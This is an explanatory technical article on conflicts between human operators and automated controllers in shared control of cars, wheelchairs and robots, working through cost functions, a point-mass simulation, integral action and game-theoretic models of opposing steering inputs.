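# Conflicting objectives in shared control: how operators and automated controllers come to work against each other

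## Shared control, and two kinds of disagreement between operator and automation

In shared control, a person and an automated controller act on the same system at the same time to perform the same task. Examples include cars with steering assistance, surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and remotely operated robots. Here, "operator" means the person, whether a driver, pilot, teleoperator or wheelchair user, and "automation" means the controller. The two can work against each other, and some of these conflicts continue even when both have correct information.

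When a car has a steering assistant, the driver and the assistant's motor may both turn the same wheel. If both detect an obstacle in the middle of the road, the driver may steer to the left of it while the assistant steers to the right. Either path would be safe, but the wheel can have only one position at a time, and if the two efforts roughly cancel, the car continues towards the obstacle. *Role Negotiation in a Haptic Shared Control Framework* (2016) starts from this example and warns that the simple sum of the two commands is "most likely dangerous". Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues more generally that a weighted average of a safe command from the operator and a safe command from the automation can cause a collision, even with stationary obstacles, and that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen.

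### What counts as shared control

The meaning of "shared control" varies by field. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found no single definition and proposed one in which the person and the robot interact at the same time in a cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. A collision warning falls outside this definition because it informs the driver but doesn't act. So does electronic stability control that works faster than any human could. The requirement that either side could do the task alone matters for conflict because a partner able to do the whole task also has a plan for all of it, which may differ from the other's.

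In traded control, only one side acts at a time, as with an autopilot that the driver switches off with a button. Abbink and colleagues trace the distinction between traded and shared control to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. In supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan introduced in 1967 for remote robots, the person sets intermediate goals and monitors progress while the machine reaches those goals by itself. Disagreements in traded and supervisory control tend to lead to a takeover or a new instruction, while in shared control both sides act on the disagreement at once through their separate inputs.

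Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, use the term more broadly, to include a driver who steers while adaptive cruise control manages the speed. The driver and the automation then handle different parts of the driving and have little reason to conflict. The conflicts discussed here arise when both control the same thing, which engineers arrange in two main ways. In haptic shared control, both apply force to one control, such as a steering wheel, so each can sense the other's force. In input-mixing shared control, a computer blends the driver's command with its own before sending the result to the road wheels. Conflict is easy to notice in haptic shared control. According to Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, a driver who wants to steer differently from the controller has to fight its torque, which is one reason drivers reject such systems.

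### How engineers describe the two sides

A cost function is a formula that scores how bad a course of action is, and a controller chooses actions that keep the score low. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, built a steering controller whose cost function covered the next six seconds and added two penalties, one for fast steering and one for distance from the centre of the track. A separate, strict rule prevented the controller from choosing a path that ran into an obstacle it had detected. For convenience, researchers often model the operator in the same way, as if the person were also keeping a score low, without having to assume that drivers actually calculate one.

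The reference is the state or path that one side is trying to reach or follow. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, give the driver and the automation separate references, which need not be the same. In a simulation by Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, a modelled person and a controller move one point across a plane. The person's reference is the position (5, 0) and the controller's is (5, 0.6). The person's cost function also puts four times as much weight on excess speed as the controller's does. Two sides can thus have different objectives because their references differ or because they weight criteria such as speed differently.

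Authority is how strongly one side's input affects the joint result. The designers of the simulated assistant in *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) capped its motor at 5 newton-metres of torque, so that the driver could always overpower it. Arbitration is the rule that combines the two inputs or shifts authority between the two sides. The simplest rule is a weighted average, which Wang and colleagues write as

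*u* = λ*u*ₕ + (1 − λ)*u*꜀

where *u*ₕ is the driver's input, *u*꜀ is the controller's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the driver's authority. With λ at one half, ten degrees to the left and ten degrees to the right average to zero, and the car of the opening example goes straight ahead.

An action conflict occurs when the two inputs oppose each other or differ markedly in size. Varga and colleagues score each feature from 0 to 1. Such measures describe what is happening at the controls but not why. A driver who has not noticed a lorry may produce the same scores as one who has noticed it and prefers another way round.

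### Five places where a conflict can start

Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016), in *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, name five possible sources of conflict: intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and action implementation. The table gives a steering example of each, along with what would happen to the conflict if both sides had the same correct information.

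| Source | Example | With the same correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The driver is making for an exit; the assistant's reference stays in the lane | Remains, unless the assistant's task is to serve the driver's goal |
| Information gathering | The driver sees a cyclist whom the camera misses | Ends |
| Information processing | Both register an object; the driver recognises a stone, the assistant classifies it as a paper bag | Ends |
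| Decision-making | Both mean to pass the stone; the driver wants a wider gap | Remains if the two weigh costs differently; ends if one side miscalculated |
| Action implementation | Both have chosen the same path; the driver's hand slips, or the motor lags | Can remain, with no difference in aims |

Intent needs the most care, because an automation that was never given the operator's goal can fail to serve it. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a robot whose operator and control system could both change its level of autonomy. The operator sometimes left the planned route to explore or to avoid something unforeseen, while the system went on optimising the path between its existing waypoints. It lacked the new goal, or the context that explained the operator's action. If such a system would drop its waypoints once given the new goal, the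 conflict is about information, even though it looks like a clash of purposes. A lane-keeping assistant with a fixed reference, by contrast, would still steer for the lane centre even if its designers gave it the driver's destination.

Disagreements over decisions also fall into two kinds. The driving study that capped the motor's torque separates disagreement over the manoeuvre (overtake or stay behind) from disagreement over the path of a manoeuvre that both sides have chosen. The second kind can last a long time without either side being wrong. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, study a robot hand that a person guides remotely. Both sides know the target pose, but the operator may want to grasp the object from the side while the robot plans to approach from above. Bowman and Zhang attribute such disagreement to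 the operator's misperception or preference, and note that neither side's actions are incorrect for the task. Better information would resolve only the disagreement caused by misperception.

Failures in action implementation, such as a weak grip or a slow motor, are hard to classify. They persist even when both sides know about them, but they don't mean that the two sides have different objectives. It is best to set these failures aside first, then look for a conflict of objectives only among the inputs that each side intended.

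*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (2023) classifies conflicts differently, as conflicts of observation, interpretation or action, and lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage as causes. Most of these causes can create conflict by corrupting what one side knows or does, but sabotage is an exception because a saboteur may be perfectly informed.

### Would sharing everything end it?

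The distinction in the table's last column depends on whether an action conflict would end if the operator and the controller shared all their information. If it would, it is a conflict of perception. If both have the same correct information and still push in different directions, it is a conflict of objectives. A controller's information here means only the facts and estimates that enter its calculation.

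Each side's plan counts as part of the information it has, which changes how some versions of the opening example are classified. If the obstacle sits exactly in the centre and neither side has any reason to prefer left or right, the two paths are equally good, and either side could follow the other's choice without losing anything if it knew of it in time. The controller that Bhardwaj and colleagues built does something similar. It works out a new path about every 0.3 seconds, starting each time from the current steering angle, so that the plan conforms better to what the driver is already doing. A tie of this sort is a conflict of perception, because each side lacks information about the other's plan. It becomes a conflict of objectives when something makes the two paths unequal, for instance when the driver needs the turning on the left and the assistant's reference path runs to the right.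 That conflict can remain even when each side knows the other's aim.

There are four cases, depending on whether the driver, the automation, both or neither detects an obstacle. If only the driver detects it, the automation keeps to its old path and pulls the car back whenever the driver leaves it. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) simulated this situation and found that giving the automation more authority increased the modelled driver's effort and made avoidance worse. The pull disappears if the automation is given the obstacle's position and its cost function penalises collisions. If only the automation detects the obstacle, the wheel turns for no reason the driver can see, and a driver who holds it straight is resisting help. Explaining the turn to the driver would end this conflict too. If neither detects the obstacle, there is no conflict,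 but the car hits it. If both detect it and still steer in opposite directions, the cause is a tie between the two directions, a miscalculation or a real difference in objectives.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built the first, second and last of these into a driving simulator. They hid two of the ten obstacles on each run from the driver and two others from the automation. Both could detect the remaining six, yet collisions still occurred at some of those, and the fact that both could detect them does not explain why.

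Disagreements about predictions are harder to classify. Trautman imagines an operator steering a robot through a crowd that is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the signal that the lift is coming, expects the crowd to clear, and directs the robot straight ahead. The automation doesn't predict that the crowd will clear, so it moves slowly along the wall. Trautman describes this as a conflict of perception, because the operator knows something that the automation does not. But if the robot had a microphone, both would have the same information, and the operator could still predict that the people will move while the automation predicts that they will stay.

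A forecast can be right or wrong about the world, so a difference in forecasts counts as a disagreement about perception, and the test should compare the two sides after giving them the same forecast. Nobody has the correct forecast at the moment of acting, so an observer often cannot classify such a conflict until the crowd has moved or failed to move. Even with the same forecast, the two sides may still disagree about objectives. If both put the chance that the way stays blocked at one in ten, an operator in a hurry may accept that risk, while a controller with a heavy penalty for collisions will not.

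### When the automation's resistance is useful

Itoh and colleagues observe that conflict between operator and automation is undesirable when the human is right, because it is a nuisance and degrades performance, but desirable when the machine is right, because its opposition can warn, assist or overrule the operator. In another of Trautman's examples, a distracted operator drives a robot towards a low obstacle that only the robot's laser scanner has detected. The operator is better off if the controller resists.

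The same firmness does harm when the automation is wrong. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) compared groups of drivers whose assistants held the wheel more or less stiffly. When the automation worked as intended, drivers with the stiff version hit 6 of 128 obstacles and drivers with the soft version hit 29. When the experimenters made the automation adversarial, drivers with the stiff version hit 7 of 8 obstacles and drivers with the soft version hit 3 of 8. Eight obstacles per group is a small sample, but the difference is in the expected direction.

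A simple safety rule also doesn't separate good resistance from bad. A rule that ignores any unsafe-looking command from the operator would protect the distracted operator. In Trautman's example of the crowd by the lift, however, it would override the operator, who alone understood the situation, and the robot would end up caught between the people and the lift doors. Abbink and colleagues recommend instead that the operator always have the time and ability to influence what the robot does.

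"Right" has a fairly clear meaning in all these examples, because an obstacle is either present or not. Its meaning is less clear when objectives conflict. A driver may want a wider gap than the assistant keeps, even when both have correct information about the road. Deciding which should prevail then requires a standard that neither of them supplies.

### Different aims, and failed stand-ins

In some conflicts, the automation simply serves a different objective from the operator's. Suppose the owner of a delivery van fits an accelerator pedal that pushes back above a certain speed to save fuel, while the driver wants to finish the round on time. The pedal does what the owner bought it to do, and nobody meant it to reflect the driver's wishes, so the conflict is between the owner and the driver.

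In other cases the designers meant the automation's objective to represent the operator's, but it does so imperfectly. The intended objective is what the automation was supposed to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that it optimises instead. Whether distance from the centreline is a proxy depends on the setting. Bhardwaj and colleagues told their participants to keep as close to the centreline as possible while avoiding obstacles, so their controller's cost function closely matched the participants' instructions. On a public road, the same cost function would be an imperfect proxy for driving well, because it would penalise a driver for moving away from the centreline to give a cyclist room.

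Designers can try to narrow the gap between operator and automation by modelling the automation on human behaviour, as Abbink and colleagues advise, but the model only approximates the actual operator. The 2022 study of driver workloads suggests that driver and automation may share the goal of overtaking and still follow different paths, because the driver does not behave like the automation's model of a driver.

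The two situations can feel identical to the driver, but they need different fixes. In the cyclist example, a better formula would help the driver, and the designers would have no reason to object. A better formula for the van's pedal would only save fuel more precisely, and someone would still have to decide whether fuel or punctuality comes first.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Several formal versions of the law differ on when and how badly the measure fails. The law matters for shared control because a centreline formula may serve the driver well enough while the controller follows it loosely, but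 less well as the controller follows it more strictly.

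## Why a fixed difference in goals leaves a lasting opposing force

A controller that follows its reference more strictly also pushes harder against an operator who is aiming for something else. Even without a fault or misunderstanding, two controllers with slightly different references can hold a machine at a point between their targets and keep pushing against each other for as long as the references differ. The simulation by Varga and colleagues is simple enough to show this with a hand calculation. It models the human with a formula of the same kind as the automation, and the paper leaves experiments with people to future work.

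### A point mass with two controllers

The simulated machine is a point mass whose state is its position and velocity in two dimensions. Every 0.025 seconds, the modelled person and the automation each calculate an acceleration, and the mass receives the average of the two. The person's reference is (5, 0) and the automation's is (5, 0.6), so they differ only in the sideways direction, by 0.6 units of length (the paper does not state whether these are metres).

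Each side has a cost function that adds up penalties over all future time steps:

*J* = Σ [(*x* − *r*)ᵀ*Q*(*x* − *r*) + *u*ᵀ*Ru*]

Here *x* is the state, *r* the reference, *u* the acceleration, and *Q* and *R* are tables of weights. The raised T belongs to matrix notation, and in this case the expression just squares each quantity, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. For the sideways direction alone, with *y* for position and *v* for velocity, the penalties at each step are:

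person: 20*y*² + 12*v*² + *u*²

automation: 30(*y* − 0.6)² + 3*v*² + *u*²

The first term penalises distance from the target. Because the distance is squared, an error of 20 centimetres is penalised four times as heavily as an error of 10. The second term penalises speed, since both references have a velocity of zero, and a heavier weight on it produces a gentler approach. The last term penalises effort. Without it, driving the mass to the target with enormous accelerations would give the lowest total penalty.

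For a machine this simple, a standard calculation called the Riccati equation converts such a cost function into the rule that minimises it:

*u* = −*K*(*x* − *r*)

*K* contains the gains, which set how much acceleration each unit of error produces. With the published gains, the person's sideways command is −7.3*y* − 4.2*v* and the automation's is −5.2(*y* − 0.6) − 3.6*v*. Neither command includes the other side's target. In each, the position term acts like a spring between the mass and the target, and the velocity term acts like a damper.

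The published figures are not fully consistent. The person's printed weights would produce a position gain of about 4.2, but the paper prints 7.3. The automation's printed gains match its weights and are those of a controller designed to act alone. The results below use the printed gains.

### Where the mass comes to rest

Varga and colleagues plot a run in which neither side changes its reference. The mass stops between the two targets while both commands stay well above zero, and they call this a persistent conflict state. They do not calculate where the mass stops or how hard each side pushes, so the derivation that follows is not theirs, although it starts from their numbers.

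When the mass is at rest its velocity is zero, so the damping parts of both commands disappear. Its acceleration is also zero, so the two commands must cancel:

−7.3*y* − 5.2(*y* − 0.6) = 0

This gives *y* = 3.12 ÷ 12.5, or about 0.25 metres from the person's target and 0.35 metres from the automation's. There, the person's command is −7.3 × 0.25, or about −1.8 metres per second squared, and the automation's is +1.8. Averaging halves both commands, and they cancel.

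The resting point is stable. If something knocks the mass away, the two springs pull it back and the two dampers slow it down, and with these gains the disturbance has almost gone after about two seconds. The mass therefore never drifts to either target, and each side's penalty keeps growing by the same amount forty times a second. Either rule acting alone would bring the mass to its own target, but the other rule always pulls it away.

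The same steps work for any position gains *K*ₕ and *K*ₐ and any references *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ, with h for the human and a for the automation:

resting point = (*K*ₕ*r*ₕ + *K*ₐ*r*ₐ) ÷ (*K*ₕ + *K*ₐ)

opposing effort of each side = *K*ₕ*K*ₐ ÷ (*K*ₕ + *K*ₐ) × the gap between the references

The effort is zero only if the references coincide or one side has no position gain, meaning it does not react to where the mass is. Replacing 7.3 with the 4.2 that the person's weights imply moves the resting point to 0.33 metres and lowers the effort to about 1.4, but the opposition lasts whichever figure is right.

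A steering wheel shared by a driver and a motor follows the same pattern. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) models each of them as turning the wheel towards an intended angle through an impedance, which is the stiffness and damping of the driver's arms or of the motor's controller. When the wheel is still and the road applies no torque, the wheel's angle is the average of the two intended angles, weighted by stiffness. In one simulation, the automation's impedance is fixed and the two intended angles are in opposite directions. The two commands cancel and the wheel stays near zero, as it does in the car that drives towards an obstacle because its driver and its assistant steer around opposite sides.

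A driver in haptic shared control feels this opposing force as a torque on the hands. In the point-mass model, a computer blends the commands from the person and the controller, so neither would push directly on the other. The person would notice only that the machine had stopped short of the target and that pushing a little harder hardly moved it.

### Measuring the opposition

Varga and colleagues define two measures of conflict, both calculated from the commands alone. Directional opposition is

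½(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two commands. It is 0 when they point the same way, ½ when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. Effort mismatch is the difference between the sizes of the two commands divided by their sum, so it is 0 when both sides push equally hard and 1 when only one side pushes. The paper adds small constants to avoid division by zero, and it scales directional opposition down when both commands are tiny.

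At the resting point the commands are equal and opposite, so directional opposition is almost exactly 1 (0.997 with the paper's constants) and effort mismatch is 0. If the mass stood still at the same sideways position but a metre short of both targets, both sides would mainly push it forwards. Directional opposition would then be only about 0.08 and effort mismatch about 0.15. The same two references can therefore produce near-agreement for most of a journey and complete opposition at the end, so a brief measurement early in a manoeuvre could miss the conflict.

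Neither measure shows how hard the two sides are pushing. Without the small constants, directional opposition at rest would be exactly 1 whether the gap was 6 millimetres or 60 centimetres. Effort mismatch at rest depends only on authority, not on the gap or the gains. If the person's share of the average rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the mass rests 0.14 metres from the person's target, the person's command falls to about 1.0 and the automation's rises to about 2.4, which gives an effort mismatch of 0.4. For an operator whose arms are getting tired, the size of the opposing effort matters more than either score.

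The paper also combines the two measures into a single conflict index, but the printed formula does not match the reported results. The index is a logistic function of a sum of non-negative terms. That function equals 0.5 at zero and rises toward 1, so the index cannot fall below 0.5, yet the paper reports that it converges to zero once the conflict is resolved. One of the terms also grows as the commands shrink, so the printed index would approach 1 when both sides stop pushing. Neither problem affects the two separate measures.

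### What changes the force

The opposing effort is proportional to the distance between the references, so halving that distance halves the effort. Higher gains increase it. If both position gains double, the mass rests in the same place but each side pushes twice as hard, at about 3.6 metres per second squared.

If only the person's gain doubles, the mass moves about 9 centimetres closer to the person's target and each side's effort rises to 2.3. An operator who pushes harder therefore gets more of what they want but also meets more resistance from the automation, because the mass is now further from the automation's target. However high the person's gain is, the automation never commands more than its own gain times the full gap, which is 5.2 × 0.6, or about 3.1.

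The same happens at a steering wheel. Suppose the driver and the motor each aim for 10 degrees, in opposite directions, with a stiffness of 1 newton-metre per radian, the starting value for the driver in Izadi and colleagues' model. The wheel stays at zero while each side keeps applying about 0.17 newton-metres of torque. If the driver doubles the stiffness of their arms by tensing opposing muscles, the wheel turns 3.3 degrees their way and the torque on each side rises by a third. The driver must keep those muscles tense to hold the wheel there, at only a third of the intended angle.

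Differences in weights have a milder effect than differences in references. If both sides aim for the same point, neither exerts any effort once the mass is at rest there, whatever the gains. They can still oppose each other on the way. Suppose, with the published gains, that a mass is one metre from a shared target and closing at 1.6 metres per second. The person commands about 0.6 towards the target, while the automation, which has already begun to brake, commands about 0.6 away from it. Both commands fade as the mass arrives.

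When two sides have the same target, a steady disturbance such as a side wind also keeps both pushing continuously, but in the same direction. The person's command is larger, in the ratio of 7.3 to 5.2, so the two sides differ only in how much of the work each does, with an effort mismatch of about 0.17 and no directional opposition. The textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* describes this arrangement for two motors that drive one shaft, where the ratio of the controllers' gains indicates how the motors share the load.

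### When both sides accumulate error

The controllers in the point-mass model react only to the current position and velocity, so the mass settles slightly off target in the side wind. Without some error, they would produce no command to hold it against the wind. Engineers usually remove this standing error with integral action, in which the controller keeps a running total of past error and adds a command proportional to it. The command keeps growing until the error is gone. *Integrated Driver and Active Steering Control for Vision-Based Lane Keeping* describes a lane-keeping controller with integral terms, designed so that the driver can still override it.

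Suppose that only the automation has integral action and the references stay 0.6 metres apart. Its running total grows as long as the mass is short of the automation's target, so the mass can come to rest only at that target. The mass is then the full 0.6 metres from the person's target. The person, whose rule is still a spring, pushes with 7.3 × 0.6, or about 4.4 metres per second squared, which is more than twice as hard as before, and the automation pushes back equally hard.

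If both sides have integral action, there is no resting point, because each side's running total stops changing only when the mass is at that side's own target, and the targets differ. Dörfler and Grammatico (2016), in *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems*, prove a result of this form for an electricity grid in which several integral controllers regulate the frequency, each with a constant error in its own frequency measurement. If the errors differ, the grid has no common steady frequency, because each controller's total would stop changing at a different frequency. When they simulated such a grid with randomly chosen errors, its frequency became unstable. A constant measurement error has the same effect on a controller's command as a shifted reference, so the proof also applies to controllers with correct sensors and different targets.

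Every real valve and motor has a limit, and *Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) shows what happens when opposing controllers reach one. It simulates two identical controllers with integral action that regulate one quantity, with targets of 50 and 52. The quantity stays at 51, so each controller has a constant error of one unit, in opposite directions. The first controller's command therefore falls steadily while the second's rises, which someone watching only the quantity would not notice. At about time 80 the first controller's command reaches zero and can go no lower. The quantity then moves to 52, the target of the controller that can still act.

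Chemical plants deliberately give two controllers different targets for the same variable. The same arrangement can work in a house with two heat sources, where the hot-water controller might be set to 23 degrees and the electric heater to 22. On most days the opposition between them leaves the electric heater off, which the owner wants because electricity costs more. The electric heater starts only when the hot-water heating is at its maximum and the temperature falls to 22 degrees.

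In the house, the losing controller's limit is harmless because it is "off". A steering motor can push in both directions, so its limit is maximum torque. A driver who can overpower a motor capped at 5 newton-metres, as in the simulated assistant described earlier, will prevail against integral action but will have to resist the full 5 newton-metres for as long as their aims differ. Without a cap below the operator's strength, the automation can overpower the operator. An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after its autopilot had kept trimming the nose further up while a pilot pushed it down.

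Keeping the gap between goals small gives little protection once a controller has integral action. Forsman and colleagues show that a small gap also drives one command to its limit, only more slowly than a large one. Woodward's *Speed Droop and Power Generation* (1991), a manufacturer's note on engine governors, describes an extreme case in which a governor set to hold a fixed speed is connected to a public grid too large for it to influence. The governor goes to full fuel if its setting is even slightly above the grid's frequency and cuts the fuel off if it is slightly below. The usual remedy is droop, which lowers the governor's speed reference as its load increases, so that it settles at a moderate load.

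Two integral controllers can oppose each other even when their references are the same. *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* simulates two motors with identical controllers and a shared target speed, and briefly disturbs the speed measurement of one of them. The measurement recovers, but the torques don't return to their earlier balance. One motor carries more than the whole load while the other brakes. The shaft still turns at the right speed, so neither controller has an error to correct. Resetting the integrators would end this conflict, because both controllers have the same target and the conflict is left over from a false measurement. The textbook's remedy is a single integrator whose output goes to both motors. If the references differed, this remedy would also require choosing which one to follow.

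### When new information would end the conflict

The pull of an assistant that has missed an obstacle can look much like the pull in the point-mass model. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, simulated such an assistant in a car travelling at 20 metres per second under input-mixing shared control. As in the point-mass model, each side has a cost function that penalises squared distance from its own reference path and squared steering effort. The automation's reference continues along the original path, while the driver's goes round the obstacle. In this emergency, the modelled driver weights path-following a thousand times as heavily as in ordinary driving.

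Giving the automation more authority makes it harder to avoid the obstacle, even though the driver model predicts the controller's response and compensates in advance. A version of the model that did not account for the controller used less effort and avoided the obstacle less well.

At any one moment the calculation is the same as for the point mass, with two references, a gap between them, and commands that partly cancel. But the gap has a different cause here. The automation's reference runs through the obstacle only because the automation lacks the obstacle's position. Li and colleagues leave path planning outside their model, but a planner that received this position would normally produce a path round the obstacle. If that path matched the driver's, the gap and the opposing effort would disappear. If it passed on the same side but closer to the obstacle, a smaller force would remain,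 and only that force would come from a conflict of objectives.

The automation can also respond to the disagreement without identifying its cause. Li and colleagues add a detector that compares the driver's steering with the steering their model predicts for a driver who intends to follow the automation's path. The detector averages the difference over one second and raises the driver's share of authority from 30 to 70 per cent when the average is too large. In the simulation, it reacted one second after the driver's intention changed, by which time the car had travelled 20 metres. The automation's path still did not account for the obstacle, so its remaining 30 per cent of authority still pulled the car towards it.

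In the point-mass model, both sides have exact information about the position and velocity of the mass, and Varga and colleagues assume that the automation also has direct access to the person's reference. The opposition still persists in the run without yielding, because the automation's rule calculates its command from its own reference alone. It fades only in the paper's other run, in which a goal-yielding rule moves the automation's reference to the person's.

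## What happens when each side anticipates or adapts to the other

Neither controller in the point-mass model takes account of the other, but real operators adapt. A driver who has used a steering assistant for a month can roughly predict how it will respond, and some controllers estimate what the driver is about to do. Once each side understands the other, both push harder in the simplest mathematical model. In experiments with people, an operator who adapts to a machine may stop opposing it while still wanting a different outcome.

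### A game with one move

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide. A conflict of objectives can be written as a game with a single move. The operator and the automation each choose a push, *u*ₕ and *u*ₐ, at the same moment, and the resulting position is the sum of the two:

*x* = *u*ₕ + *u*ₐ

The operator's target is *x* = 1 and the automation's is *x* = −1. Each side's cost is its squared miss, multiplied by a weight *q*, plus its squared effort:

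operator: *q*(*x* − 1)² + *u*ₕ²

automation: *q*(*x* + 1)² + *u*ₐ²

A large *q* means that a miss matters much more than effort. Both sides know both formulas, so better information cannot end this conflict.

The operator's best push depends on the automation's. Setting the derivative of the operator's cost to zero gives

*u*ₕ = *q*(1 − *u*ₐ) ÷ (1 + *q*)

and the same step for the automation gives *u*ₐ = −*q*(1 + *u*ₕ) ÷ (1 + *q*). At a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, both equations hold at once, so neither side can lower its cost by changing its own push alone. The only solution here is *u*ₕ = *q* and *u*ₐ = −*q*. The position is 0, each side misses by 1, and each has a cost of *q* + *q*². If both stopped pushing, the position would still be 0 and each cost would be only *q*.

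| | *q* = 1 | *q* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each side at the Nash equilibrium | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to each side at the Nash equilibrium | 2 | 20 |
| Cost to each side if both stop pushing | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to a side that stops alone | 4 | 100 |
| Cost to a side that makes its best push while the other stays idle | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last two rows show why both sides keep pushing. With *q* = 4, if the operator lets go at the equilibrium, the automation still pushes with −4. The position moves to −4, five units from the operator's target, and the operator's cost rises from 20 to 100. Both sides being idle isn't stable either, because the operator could then push with 0.8 and cut their own cost from 4 to 0.8, while the automation's cost would rise from 4 to about 13. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which the choices that are best for each party individually leave both worse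 off.

The opposing pushes grow if the two sides respond in turn. With *q* = 4, the operator first pushes with 0.8, the automation responds with −1.44, the operator increases the push to 1.95, the automation responds with −2.36, and so on until both pushes reach 4 in size. If each side had chosen its push as if it were alone, both would have stopped at 0.8. Anticipation makes the opposing pushes five times as large here, and 1 + *q* times as large in general.

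When the targets agree, anticipation instead reduces each side's effort. If both sides aimed for *x* = 1 with *q* = 1, each would push with an effort of 1/3 because it would expect help, whereas a side acting alone would push with 1/2. The efforts therefore grow because the targets differ, not because of anticipation itself.

### From one move to a whole manoeuvre

Steering is a long series of such moves, and each one changes the starting point for the next. A differential game models this as two or more players acting on a system whose state changes according to a differential equation. The game is linear-quadratic when that equation is linear and the costs are sums of squares, as they were for the point mass. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* applies the same mathematics to physical interaction between two people, two robots, or a person and a robot.

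For a single controller, the Riccati equation turned one cost function into one rule. In a linear-quadratic game there are two such equations, and each contains the other's solution. Na and Cole (2015), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction with Vehicle Active Steering*, give the full version for a car. If the state is a single number that changes at each step by the sum of the two inputs, and each effort has a weight of 1, their equations shrink to

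*T*ₕ = *q*ₕ + *T*ₕ′ ÷ (1 + *T*ₕ′ + *T*ₐ′)

*T*ₐ = *q*ₐ + *T*ₐ′ ÷ (1 + *T*ₕ′ + *T*ₐ′)

*T* measures how steeply a side's remaining cost rises as the state moves away from the target, and the prime marks its value one step later. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the manoeuvre, and the resulting values of *T* give the gains. If a controller acted alone, the denominator would not include the other side's *T*′. In this short form, both sides share one target at zero. To handle two different target paths, Na and Cole include both in the state, so each side's steering command depends on the other's path as well as its own.

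These equations are open-loop, meaning each side plans a full sequence of steering angles against the other's full sequence. Na and Cole then apply only the first angle and recalculate at the next time step. In a closed-loop game, each side can also base its strategy on how the state develops during play, which leads to different gains.

A game can also be solved as a Stackelberg game, in which one side leads and the other follows. The follower makes its best response to the leader's move, and the leader chooses knowing what that response will be. In the one-move game with *q* = 1, an operator who leads knows that the automation will cancel half of any extra push. Pushing hard is therefore less worthwhile, and the operator's best choice drops from 1 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.6.

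The two sides reach the Pareto solution by cooperating. An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the one-move game, minimising the sum of the two costs gives no effort and *x* = 0. This is the truce that neither side would keep if it minimised only its own cost, so Na and Cole describe cooperative players as entering a binding agreement.

| Solution for *q* = 1 | *u*ₕ | *u*ₐ | *x* | Operator's cost | Automation's cost |
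|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side ignores the other | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nash | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stackelberg, operator leading | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.28 |
| Pareto, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the operator leads, the operator's cost is lower than at the Nash equilibrium, but only because the operator uses less effort. The position moves towards the automation's target, and the automation's cost falls by more than the operator's.

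### A driver and a collision-avoidance system

Na and Cole simulate a car travelling at 20 metres per second when an obstacle, such as a pedestrian, suddenly appears ahead. The automation starts a lane change to the left while the driver steers to the right, and their target paths are mirror images. The automation works through active front steering, which adds its own angle to the driver's, so this is input-mixing shared control. Both sides look two seconds ahead. Each side's cost function penalises its own steering and the car's distance from that side's target path.

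Four models differ in what the driver and the controller take into account. In the decentralised model, each ignores the other's steering. In the Nash model, each compensates for the other's steering. In the Stackelberg model, the driver knows the controller's algorithm well enough to allow for its response, which makes the driver the leader. In the Pareto model, each adds the other's path error to its own cost function.

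The results follow the same pattern as the one-move game. When the driver and automation weight path errors equally, they steer in opposite directions in the decentralised model and the car stays on the central line. In the Nash model, both steering angles are larger because each side adds steering to cancel the other's until neither gains by adding more. When the driver leads in the Stackelberg model, the car ends up closer to the automation's path. To keep the car on the central line, the driver would have to weight path errors more heavily than the automation does. In the Pareto model with equal weights, neither side steers.

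With equal weights, the car therefore runs down the middle, where the obstacle is, in three of the four models. Na and Cole leave path planning outside their models, so none of the cost functions includes the obstacle, and a position halfway between two safe paths counts as a reasonable compromise. Cooperation reduces effort but does not make the pedestrian any safer. A cost function based on squared distance cannot represent that left and right are both acceptable but the middle is not.

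When the modelled driver puts more weight on path errors, the car stays closer to the driver's path in the three non-cooperative and cooperative games. This requires larger steering angles, except in the cooperative game, where the angles stay small. If the driver also penalises accumulated error, the car converges on the driver's path in all four models. This matches the point-mass result, in which the only side with integral action reaches its target.

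Sharing information would end a conflict of perception, but it can intensify a conflict of objectives, as the first two models show. The two sides steer harder against each other in the Nash model, where each uses the other's target path, than in the decentralised model, where neither does.

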